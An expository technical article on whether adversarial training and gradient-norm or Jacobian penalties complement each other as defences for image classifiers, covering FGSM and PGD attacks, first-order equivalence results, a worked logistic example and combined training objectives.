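# Combining adversarial training with gradient-norm regularisation: do the two defences add up?

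## What are adversarial training and gradient-norm regularisation?

Adversarial training and gradient-norm regularisation are two ways of training an image classifier so that small, deliberate changes to a picture do not change the classifier's prediction. An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values, scores each class on a fixed list (such as "cat" or "ship"), and predicts the class with the highest score. The classifiers here are nearly all neural networks, which are functions with many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts step by step to fit a set of labelled pictures.

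Adversarial training fits the network to pictures that an attack has altered. Gradient-norm regularisation uses unaltered pictures and adds a penalty to the training objective that grows with how steeply the network's output changes as the pixels change. Both defences address the same weakness, so combining them may not make the network harder to fool than using one alone.

### Adversarial examples and budgets

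An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model misclassifies it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made one for GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs, by shifting each pixel value in a photograph by 0.007. On the network's internal scale, that is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The change was invisible, but it altered the network's classification.

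Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples with a linear model. If a class score is a weighted sum of n pixels and the weights have average magnitude m, moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes by only ε. They argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

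Every test sets a budget ε, the largest perturbation allowed in a stated norm, because an attack with no limit could replace the whole image. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attack change every pixel by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and an ℓ2 budget allows a few large changes if the rest are small. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, described ℓ2 perturbations as more localised than ℓ∞ ones. They also mentioned the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, which favours sparse attacks that may change only one pixel.

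Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. A weak attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true value.

### MNIST and CIFAR-10

Most of the evidence comes from two small image datasets. MNIST contains black-and-white handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

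The usual MNIST budget is 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained and tested at this value in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. This is a large change, but nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits after changes of that size. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that a budget above 0.5 would be meaningless, because an attack could turn every image the same flat grey. At 0.3, a one-step attack reduced their undefended network's accuracy from 99.2% on clean images to 6.4%.

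Photographs tolerate much smaller perturbations. The common CIFAR-10 budget in the ℓ∞ norm is 8/255, which is eight steps on the 0–255 scale of a colour value and roughly a tenth of the MNIST budget. For ℓ2 attacks it is 0.5. Both budgets are used in the public leaderboards of *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which rank defences under one fixed set of attacks, AutoAttack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reuses them for its own comparison. The two budgets are far from equivalent, since changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

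*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a perturbation budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large, since even simple detectors pick out almost all the images that AutoAttack has altered at that budget. This objection matters more for deployed systems than for comparing two defences, which mainly requires that both face the same attack.

### Adversarial training

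Ordinary training lowers a loss L(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the weights, x for an image and y for its correct label. The loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

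The inner maximum in the formula is an attack that finds, for each image, the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to lower the average loss at these worst points. If the loss at the true worst point for an image is small, no attack within the budget can succeed on that image. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training uses an approximate attack.

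The cheapest one is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

∇ₓL is the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the input pixels. Its sign at each pixel shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel raises the loss, and its magnitude shows how steeply. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every pixel by the full ε. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, this single step would be the best possible ℓ∞ attack.

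Projected gradient descent, or PGD, drops that assumption. It takes a smaller step of size α, computes the input gradient again at the new point, and repeats:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

Here Π is the projection, which moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to a distance of ε. Mądry and colleagues started each run from a random point inside the budget. They used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, and 7 steps of 2 on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10.

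Szegedy and colleagues tried training on adversarial examples when they first described them, but their way of finding the examples was too slow for wide use. FGSM made such training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to train an MNIST network on an equal mix of the clean loss and the loss on FGSM examples, and the network's error on FGSM examples dropped from 89.4% to 17.9%. That test used the same attack as the training, which turned out to be a serious limitation. Mądry and colleagues found that at large perturbation budgets a network can overfit to the narrow set of images FGSM produces and have no robustness to PGD. Single-step adversarial training (one gradient step, as in FGSM) and multi-step adversarial training (several, as in PGD) are therefore quite different defences.

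The multi-step networks of Mądry and colleagues did much better, though the result depends on how hard one attacks them:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD with more steps | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

Adversarial training has improved a lot since then. The first entry on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. It is a much larger network from 2024, trained with an extra 300 million synthetic images.

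### Three gradient penalties

FGSM and PGD both work by following the input gradient. A natural response is to train the network so that this gradient is small. A gradient-norm penalty does so by adding a term to the ordinary loss, multiplied by a penalty weight λ that sets how strongly it counts. (Penalties on the gradient with respect to the weights are a different technique, despite the similar name.)

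Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used the most direct version, the squared length of the input gradient:

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_2^2$$

This is the input-gradient penalty. Its ℓ2 norm suits ℓ2 attacks. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, instead measured the gradient in the dual of the attack's norm. For ℓ∞ attacks, this is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

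The loss boils all the class scores down to one number. A second kind of penalty works on the scores themselves. Write z₁ to z_K for the K class scores, before the softmax function converts them into probabilities. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of every class score with respect to every input pixel, so for MNIST it has 10 rows and 784 columns. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, built their penalty from its squared Frobenius norm, which is just the sum of all the squared entries:

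$$\|J(x)\|_F^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_d}\right)^2$$

D is the number of pixel values. Jakubovitz and Giryes added up the quantity above over the training images and took the square root, whereas Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, penalised its average.

The input-gradient penalty and the Jacobian penalty are more closely related than they look. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, showed that for the usual cross-entropy loss

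$$\nabla_x L = J^{\top}(p-y)$$

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The input gradient is the Jacobian weighted by the prediction error. Take a training image to which the network gives the correct class with probability 0.999. No entry of p − y is then larger than 0.001 in size, so the input gradient can be tiny even where the Jacobian is large, and the input-gradient penalty has little left to reduce. The Jacobian penalty carries no such discount for images that the network already classifies with confidence.

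Hein and Andriushchenko started from the observation that a prediction depends only on differences between scores. Their cross-Lipschitz penalty, over n training images, is

$$\frac{1}{nK^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{l,m=1}^{K}\big\|\nabla_x z_l(x_i)-\nabla_x z_m(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

Expanding the squares shows how this penalty differs from the Jacobian penalty. For each image, the double sum equals 2K times the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, minus twice the squared length of the sum of the K class gradients. A change that raises all scores equally therefore adds nothing to the penalty, which is reasonable because it alters neither the prediction nor the loss.

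The penalty comes from Hein and Andriushchenko's proof that a prediction cannot change within a certain distance of an image. That distance is larger when the winning class leads by a larger score, and smaller when the differences between class gradients are large anywhere in a ball around the image. The penalty measures those differences only at the training images, so it is a proxy for the quantity in the proof.

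### From double backpropagation to a defence

Gradient-norm regularisation was invented more than twenty years before it was used against attacks. In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, Drucker and Le Cun (1991) improved accuracy on characters outside the training set by penalising changes in the output due to small changes in the input. They called the method double backpropagation because it runs the usual derivative calculation twice, once for the input gradient and once for the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights. They had to work out the derivatives by hand, and slow hardware limited them to small networks.

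Researchers then reinvented gradient-norm regularisation repeatedly. Varga and colleagues, who were among them, found that the earlier papers seldom cited one another. Some of the reinventions were already meant to defend against attacks. Gu and Rigazio, for example, proposed a related layer-by-layer penalty in 2014, according to *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018). The paper that introduced defensive distillation, another defence, mentioned double backpropagation as a possibility but did not test it.

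Three papers tested gradient penalties in 2017 and 2018. Hein and Andriushchenko tried their penalty on kernel methods and on networks with one hidden layer. Ross and Doshi-Velez compared double backpropagation with distillation and single-step adversarial training on MNIST and two other sets of character images. Jakubovitz and Giryes added the Jacobian penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training, and extended the comparison to CIFAR-10. In 2019, Finlay and Oberman called the evidence mixed and noted that input-gradient penalties had not yet matched multi-step adversarial training.

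### Why use both?

Neither defence is good enough alone. Adversarial training leaves more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 test images open to attack even in the best leaderboard entry. It also lowers clean accuracy. The network with 87.3% in the table above reaches 95.2% after ordinary training. Adversarial training also protects mainly within the budget used in training. On MNIST, the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network drops sharply soon after ε passes 0.3.

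A gradient penalty has a different weakness, because it constrains the slope only at the training images and very near them. Finlay and Oberman warned that in networks built from ReLUs, the standard piecewise-linear units, the loss can rise steeply a short distance from a point where the gradient is small. Responding to a similar worry, Varga and colleagues argued that training does not in practice find solutions that are flat at the training points and steep elsewhere. But their evidence was accuracy on clean images, and an attack searches for the steep places that ordinary test images miss. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) repeats the objection and cites evidence that combining the penalty with adversarial training increases robustness.

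One reason to doubt that the two defences add up is that they may be much the same. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019) cites a proof that double backpropagation is equivalent to adversarial training with ℓ2 examples. The proof relies on a first-order approximation.

In trained networks, though, the two defences seem to have different effects. Jakubovitz and Giryes measured the average Frobenius norm of the Jacobian on MNIST, both at the original images and at images altered by DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest point where the prediction changes. Without a defence, the norm averaged 0.14 at the original images and 0.188 at the altered ones. Adversarial training left the norm at the original images almost unchanged, at 0.141, and lowered it to 0.143 at the altered ones. The Jacobian penalty lowered the two averages to 0.032 and 0.055. Ross and Doshi-Velez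 likewise found that the input gradients of their adversarially trained networks were about as large as those of undefended ones. Neither comparison included multi-step adversarial training, which might flatten the network more. Still, the results give a practical reason to try combining the defences, because the penalty flattens the network around each training image, while adversarial training trains it on points further out, where the penalty is not computed.

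## Is a gradient penalty just adversarial training in another form?

For very small perturbations, adversarial training and an input-gradient penalty reduce the same quantity, provided that the penalty measures the gradient in the norm that matches the attack. This equivalence suggests that adding a penalty to adversarial training does little more than a larger perturbation budget would. But it relies on an approximation that can be far off at the usual test budgets, and many penalties differ from the one it assumes, so the two defences may still complement each other.

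### The first-order equivalence

Let g stand for the input gradient ∇ₓL at a clean image x. Taylor's theorem splits the loss at a nearby image x + δ into three parts:

$$L(x+\delta) = L(x) + g\cdot\delta + R(\delta)$$

The product g·δ multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient at that pixel and adds up the results. The remainder R(δ) is the difference between the actual change in loss and this linear estimate. It is zero if the loss is linear between the two images, and it grows with curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the input changes.

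Adversarial training lowers the largest value of L(x + δ) within the budget ε. Since L(x) does not depend on δ, an attacker who ignores the remainder only has to make g·δ as large as possible. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker move each pixel independently by up to ε, so the best choice is to move every pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which is the FGSM step. Each pixel then adds ε times the absolute value of its gradient entry, so g·δ equals ε‖g‖₁. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best δ points along g, and g·δ equals ε‖g‖₂.

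The dual norm covers both cases, because its definition is the largest value that the product can reach with a perturbation of size 1:

$$\|g\|_* = \max_{\|u\|\le 1} g\cdot u$$

Scaling u up to the budget gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|g\|_*$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary loss plus an input-gradient penalty with weight λ = ε.

Xie and Huo (2024), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_\infty$-Perturbation*, give a rigorous version for the average over a dataset, showing that the error divided by the budget ε goes to zero as ε does. Their proof requires a differentiable loss whose gradient is uniformly continuous. ReLU networks do not strictly meet this condition, since their gradient jumps wherever one linear piece meets the next. For smooth losses under an ℓ2 budget, *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations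 via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) gives an explicit bound. If the gradient changes by at most C per unit of distance, the error is at most Cε²/2.

These results concern the true worst-case perturbation. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, proved the equivalence for training with a one-step attack. By their Lemma 3.1, the loss under this attack equals the ordinary loss plus ε‖g‖_*, up to terms of order ε². The one-step attack already maximises g·δ, so the loss it reaches is within order ε² of the true maximum, and the extra steps of PGD can increase it only by an amount of that order.

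Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM losses, which changes the weight. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, worked this case out in their Proposition 3:

$$\tfrac12\big(L(x)+L(x+\delta)\big) \approx L(x) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|g\|_*$$

Only half of the objective contains the attack, so the penalty has weight ε/2.

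The norm in all these formulas is not squared, whereas Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised the squared length. Finlay and Oberman obtained the squared version by giving the attacker a different constraint. Their attacker may use a perturbation of any size but pays a cost of ‖δ‖²/(2τ), where a larger τ makes big perturbations cheaper. The attacker's best result is then at most

$$L(x) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|g\|_*^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\tau}{1-\tau C}$$

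where C is the largest curvature of the loss. The bound holds only while τ is below 1/C. Curvature therefore raises the weight that the penalty needs, and beyond a certain attack strength no weight is enough. The choice between the two versions also affects which images matter most. The squared penalty pushes hardest on images where the gradient is already steep and hardly at all on flat ones.

### What the equivalence predicts for a combination

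Suppose that someone trains on worst-case perturbations of size ε and adds a penalty λ‖g‖_* in the matching norm. To first order, the objective is

$$L(x) + (\varepsilon+\lambda)\,\|g\|_*$$

which is also the objective of adversarial training with a budget of ε + λ and no penalty. (With the equal mix of clean and adversarial losses, the corresponding budget is ε + 2λ.) In this regime the two defences are largely redundant. The penalty may well increase robustness, but so would a larger training budget.

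Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the equivalence on CIFAR-10. They trained small convolutional networks with ℓ1 and ℓ2 input-gradient penalties, the cross-Lipschitz penalty, and adversarial training using one-step ℓ∞ attacks, one-step ℓ2 attacks or seven-step PGD. They trained with each method at a range of strengths, then attacked all the networks with PGD. When they plotted accuracy and vulnerability against training strength, each gradient penalty's curves nearly matched those of the corresponding one-step attack. All the methods, including PGD training, gave about the same trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability, except the cross-Lipschitz penalty, which did much worse at high strengths.

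Their attack budget was 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255, and the theory should work best at such small budgets. They also tested each defence separately, so the claim that combining them is redundant is an inference from their curves.

### A worked example

A logistic classifier shows how quickly the approximation can fail. It computes a score, w·x, and predicts one of two classes from the score's sign. Its margin m is the score if the correct class is positive and minus the score otherwise, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)).

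An ℓ∞ attack can lower the margin by at most ε‖w‖₁, so the exact worst-case loss is easy to find. For an image with margin 2 and weights with an ℓ1 norm of 10, the clean loss is 0.127. Its slope with respect to the margin has size 0.119, so the input gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 1.19, and the penalised loss is 0.127 + 1.19ε.

| Budget ε | Margin after the attack | Exact worst-case loss | Penalised loss |
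|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.246 |
| 0.3 | −1 | 1.313 | 0.485 |

At ε = 0.01 the penalised loss matches the true value to three decimals. At 0.1 it is about a fifth too low, and at 0.3 it is less than half the true value. The loss of 0.485 in the last row is also below 0.693, the loss at the decision boundary, which would mean that the classifier still gets the image right, when the attack has actually changed its prediction.

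Curvature causes the gap. The penalty uses only the slope at the clean image, but the loss gets steeper as the attack proceeds. Its slope with respect to the margin is 0.119 at the start, 0.269 at a margin of 1 and 0.731 at a margin of −1. Adding the second-order Taylor term raises the estimate to 0.299 at ε = 0.1, which is close, and to 0.957 at ε = 0.3, which is still far too low.

No single penalty weight λ can make up the difference for every image. To reproduce the worst-case loss at ε = 0.3, this image would need a weight of about 1.0, an image with margin 5 would need 1.8, and one that the classifier gets badly wrong, with margin −5, would need only 0.30. The penalty is accurate where the classifier is already wrong, but too weak on correctly classified images, which are the ones an attacker wants to change.

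The score in this example is linear in the pixels, so all the curvature comes from the logistic loss, whereas in a deep network the scores curve as well.

### Three conditions for robustness

A small gradient is therefore not enough. Finlay and Oberman derived what else a classifier needs, using a loss ℓ equal to the highest output for any wrong class minus the output for the correct class. This loss is negative as long as the prediction is right, so an attack has to raise it to zero. Let ω(ε) be the most by which the straight-line estimate can fall short of the true loss within the budget. Then

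$$\ell(x+\delta) \le \ell(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_* + \omega(\varepsilon)$$

and no attack of size ε succeeds if the right-hand side stays below zero. Rearranged, the requirement is

$$\frac{-\ell(x)-\omega(\varepsilon)}{\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*} > \varepsilon$$

A classifier is more robust when the gap between its current loss and the loss at which it misclassifies is large, and when the gradient and the linearisation error ω(ε) are small. In the logistic example, the gap is 2, the gradient norm is 10, and the linearisation error is zero because this loss leaves out the logarithm. The classifier is therefore safe up to a budget of 2/10 = 0.2, which agrees with the table.

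The condition on the gap is why one cannot judge a defence by its gradients alone. Dividing all of a network's scores by ten divides the gradient of ℓ by ten, but it also divides the gap by ten, so the network is as easy to fool as before. Finlay and Oberman used this point to explain why one form of defensive distillation failed, since it flattened the outputs and shrank the gap along with the gradient.

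The conditions also suggest how the two defences could complement each other. Ordinary training widens the gap, and a penalty shrinks the gradient, but a penalty at the clean image does not directly limit ω(ε). Adversarial training lowers the loss at a distance from the image, where the loss reflects the gap, the gradient and the linearisation error together. If the network is strongly curved, a perturbed image therefore provides training information that the clean gradient lacks. Nobody can compute ω(ε) exactly for a deep network. Finlay and Oberman estimated it from samples, so the resulting safe distance is approximate and not guaranteed.

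### Multi-step attacks and the operator norm

If adversarial training with PGD is not equivalent to an input-gradient penalty at realistic budgets, it may still be equivalent to some other penalty. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, found one. It is the operator norm of the Jacobian J:

$$\|J\|_{p,q} = \max_{\|v\|_p=1}\|Jv\|_q$$

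This is the largest change in the class scores, measured in the ℓq norm, that a perturbation of ℓp norm 1 can cause if the network is linear. When p = q = 2, it is the largest singular value of J.

The standard way to compute the largest singular value is the power method. It starts from a random direction v, multiplies it by J, multiplies the result by the transpose of J, rescales, and repeats. With each repetition, v turns towards the direction that J stretches most. A PGD step does nearly the same thing, since it runs an image forwards through the network and then runs derivatives backwards to the pixels. As long as J is constant, the forward pass multiplies by J and the backward pass multiplies by its transpose.

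Roth and colleagues proved that the match is exact under three conditions. The attack must maximise the distance between the clean and the perturbed scores, whereas PGD normally maximises the loss. All allowed perturbations must lie inside one linear piece of the ReLU network. The attack must also take steps so large that each one ends at the edge of the budget. It needs several steps because the distance between scores is zero at the clean image and rises in every direction that changes the scores, so there is no single gradient to follow there.

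An input-gradient penalty corresponds to a single backward pass from a direction fixed in advance by the loss, which is usually a poor guide to the direction that J stretches most. The Frobenius norm used in Jacobian penalties is never smaller than the largest singular value, but penalising it acts on all the singular values rather than just the largest. Roth and colleagues therefore also expected both penalties to protect less well against multi-step attacks than the operator norm.

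On CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues tuned the operator-norm penalty until its clean accuracy was close to that of adversarial training. With a seven-layer network and ℓ∞ attacks, the two methods reached clean accuracies of 83.0% and 82.9%, compared with 93.5% for ordinary training. They also stayed about equally accurate as the attacks grew stronger. Roth and colleagues then trained a series of networks, gradually shifting the weight from one objective to the other. The results changed so little across the series that they called the two methods equivalent.

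This is the most direct evidence for redundancy, but it has two limits. First, the mixture was a weighted average, so more of one defence always meant less of the other, and the experiment did not test both at full strength. Second, Roth and colleagues offered two ways to compute the penalty and preferred the one that compares the scores at x with those at x + εv, a full perturbation budget away. Their listed settings for the penalty include the same ε as for adversarial training. This version of the penalty is computed partly on perturbed images, which makes it much closer to adversarial training than a penalty that uses the derivative at the clean image.

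In their measurements, a normally trained network quickly departed from its linear approximation along adversarial directions, while networks trained with PGD or with the operator-norm penalty stayed nearly linear up to about the perturbation budget used in training. Successful adversarial training thus creates the conditions under which the equivalence holds, so the better it has worked, the less a matching penalty should add.

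### Penalties on all the class scores

The first-order proof concerns the gradient of the loss, so it does not cover a Jacobian penalty, which acts on every class score. Because ∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y), penalising the loss gradient regularises the scores only in the direction of the prediction error p − y, as Finlay and colleagues pointed out.

That direction changes during an attack. As the network loses confidence in the correct class, p − y grows and turns towards whichever wrong class is gaining. An input-gradient penalty at the clean image reflects neither change. In the logistic example, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient rises from 1.19 at the clean image to 7.31 at ε = 0.3, while that of the score's gradient is 10 throughout. A penalty on the score's gradient therefore accounts for the full slope even at the clean image. Of the ways the equivalence fails, this one gives the clearest reason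 to expect a gain from combining the defences, because ordinary adversarial training does not imply a penalty on the score's gradient even for tiny budgets.

Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, connected the Jacobian penalty to adversarial training with an inequality. For an ℓ2 budget and the usual cross-entropy loss, their argument runs

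$$\varepsilon\|g\|_2 = \varepsilon\|J^{\top}(p-y)\|_2 \le \varepsilon\sqrt2\,\|J\|_F \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \varepsilon\,\|J\|_F^2$$

The first inequality holds because p − y is never longer than √2 and no matrix stretches a vector by more than its Frobenius norm. The second holds because 2ab is at most a² + b². For an ℓ∞ budget, the corresponding bound is ε times the sum of the absolute values of all the Jacobian's entries. The ordinary loss plus a Jacobian penalty is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case loss, to the extent that the first-order approximation holds.

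Because this is only an upper bound, a small Jacobian implies a small first-order worst-case loss, but a network with a large Jacobian can also have a small worst-case loss. The bound is often very loose, since p − y is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and the proof replaces its length with 1.41. In the logistic example, the same reasoning gives upper bounds of 1.127 and 3.127 for true worst-case losses of 0.313 and 1.313. Wu and Li acknowledged that the theoretical weight may be too strong, and multiplied the penalty by an adjustable factor.

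They tested the idea on MNIST with a five-layer fully connected network and only 1,000 training images. The attack was PGD with 20 steps.

| Attack and budget | Penalty strength | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | none | 89.5% | 69.2% |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 0.01 | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 0.1 | 93.6% | 87.6% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.03 | none | 89.5% | 70.3% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.03 | 0.001 | 92.7% | 87.2% |
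| ℓ∞, ε = 0.03 | 0.005 | 92.8% | 88.7% |

The penalty strength is the adjustable factor times ε, so the full theoretical weight would be 0.5 in the ℓ2 rows and 0.03 in the ℓ∞ rows. The penalties in the table were at most a fifth of that. In the one run that Wu and Li plotted, the penalised loss still stayed above the loss under PGD throughout training, on both the training and the test images, and the two fell together. This supports using the penalised loss as a stand-in for the worst-case loss, though the theorem does not guarantee it at these strengths. The ℓ∞ budget was a tenth of the usual one for MNIST, and there was no adversarially trained network for comparison. Clean accuracy also rose, probably in part because the training set was tiny and an unpenalised network overfits it badly.

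Wu and Li also proved that smaller Jacobian norms tighten a bound on the gap between training and test performance under attack. The bound is far too loose to predict whether a Jacobian penalty would help adversarial training carry its robustness over to new images. One of its factors is 12 times the square root of the number of weights per training image, which exceeds 100 in their own experiment.

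The Jacobian penalty is more closely related to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that minimises the clean loss plus β times the largest divergence between the predictions for x and x + δ, where β sets the weight on robustness. Helland and VanHoudnos, in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, expanded the divergence term for small budgets. The divergence is zero at δ = 0 and never negative, so its gradient there is zero and the leading term is second-order. That term is a Jacobian penalty with weight βε²/2, in which a matrix that depends on the predicted probabilities weights the classes. A Jacobian penalty should therefore overlap more with TRADES than with adversarial training on labels. The overlap is still partial, because the weighting matrix shrinks towards zero for confident predictions.

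### Mismatched norms and weak attacks

The equivalence pairs ℓ∞ attacks with the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, yet many penalties use the ℓ2 norm whatever the attack. For an image with D pixel values,

$$\|g\|_2 \le \|g\|_1 \le \sqrt{D}\,\|g\|_2$$

and √D is about 55 on CIFAR-10. An ℓ2 penalty with weight ε could therefore be up to 55 times too weak against an ℓ∞ attack of size ε.

Rescaling λ may be enough to correct a mismatch of norms. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient were almost exactly proportional across their networks, whichever defence they had used, and that either penalty protected against either attack. They attributed this to gradient entries behaving like independent random numbers of similar size. The ratio would change if training concentrated the gradient on a few pixels, but otherwise the mismatch is a weak reason to expect a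 gain from combining the defences.

The two methods differ more seriously when adversarial training uses a weak attack. In theory, one step finds the worst perturbation, but Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained with FGSM at large budgets can fail against PGD. The loss must then curve so much within the budget that the FGSM step lands on a harmless point while dangerous ones lie nearby. Training lowers the loss only at the point the attack finds. A gradient penalty does not depend on the attack's success, so it could constrain the network where the attack fails.

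The penalty could also do harm, because applying it at the clean image shrinks the gradient that FGSM follows. When the gradient's entries are close to zero, their signs no longer reliably indicate which perturbation raises the loss most. The penalty helps a one-step attack if it makes the loss closer to linear, but may hinder the attack if it only flattens the loss at the clean image.

### Where the penalty measures the gradient

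When both defences run together, the penalty can use the gradient at the clean image or at the perturbed one. The choice makes no difference to first order, but it does at realistic budgets. In the logistic example, suppose adversarial training at ε = 0.1 is combined with an ℓ1 gradient penalty of weight 0.1. To first order, the combined loss should equal that of adversarial training alone at ε = 0.2, which is 0.693. The exact combined loss is 0.432 with the gradient from the clean image and 0.582 with the gradient from the perturbed image, where the loss is steeper.

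A penalty at perturbed images acts more like a larger attack budget ε, because it amounts to a second Taylor expansion that starts where the attack ended and estimates the effect of going further. It is therefore more likely to be redundant with a larger ε, although it may take less computation than a longer attack. A penalty at clean images instead flattens the network at points where adversarial training had left the Jacobian almost unchanged in Jakubovitz and Giryes's MNIST measurements.

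That flattening may help less on new images. As training went on, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw the average gradient norm fall on the training images but rise on the test images. They suggested that away from the training points, networks tend to return to the steep gradients they had before training.

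## How are the two put into one training run?

A combined run differs from ordinary training in two places. An attack perturbs some of the images, and a penalty joins the loss before the weights change. For each batch, training lowers the average of

$$(1-a)\,L(\theta,x,y) + a\,L(\theta,x+\delta,y) + \lambda\,P(\theta,\tilde{x})$$

Here δ is the perturbation that the attack found within the budget ε, and a is the share of perturbed examples. P penalises the gradient norm at the image x̃, which is either x or x + δ. Setting λ = 0 and a = 1 gives the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and setting a = 0 gives the penalty alone.

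Researchers have made these choices very differently. On MNIST, Jakubovitz and Giryes varied a, the share of DeepFool examples in each batch of 500, from 10% to 50%. Adversarial training alone worked best at 10%, and at 40% or more it made the network easier to fool than one with no defence. With a Jacobian penalty added, 20% worked best and 50% was nearly as good, while 30% and 40% hardly improved on the penalty alone. This uneven pattern may be mostly noise, but it is a reason to tune the share separately with and without the penalty.

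The penalty weight λ does not carry over from one paper to another. Jakubovitz and Giryes used 0.1 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10, but they took the square root of a sum over images. Hoffman and colleagues used 0.01 on MNIST with half the average squared norm. The scale of the pixels matters too, because dividing every pixel value by σ multiplies the gradient by σ. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, correct for this in their objective:

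$$0.8\,L + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

Relative to the loss, their penalty has 1.5 times the weight that the first-order equivalence assigns to a budget of ε.

Among the values of λ that kept the network at least 97% as accurate on clean validation images, Ross and Doshi-Velez chose the one with the highest accuracy on FGSM examples made for other networks. Too large a λ risks pushing the Jacobian to zero, so that the classifier does not react to small changes in its input. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026), which combines PGD on each batch with a Jacobian penalty, shows that such classifiers perform worse. With a small λ, however, the Jacobian norms still grew during training.

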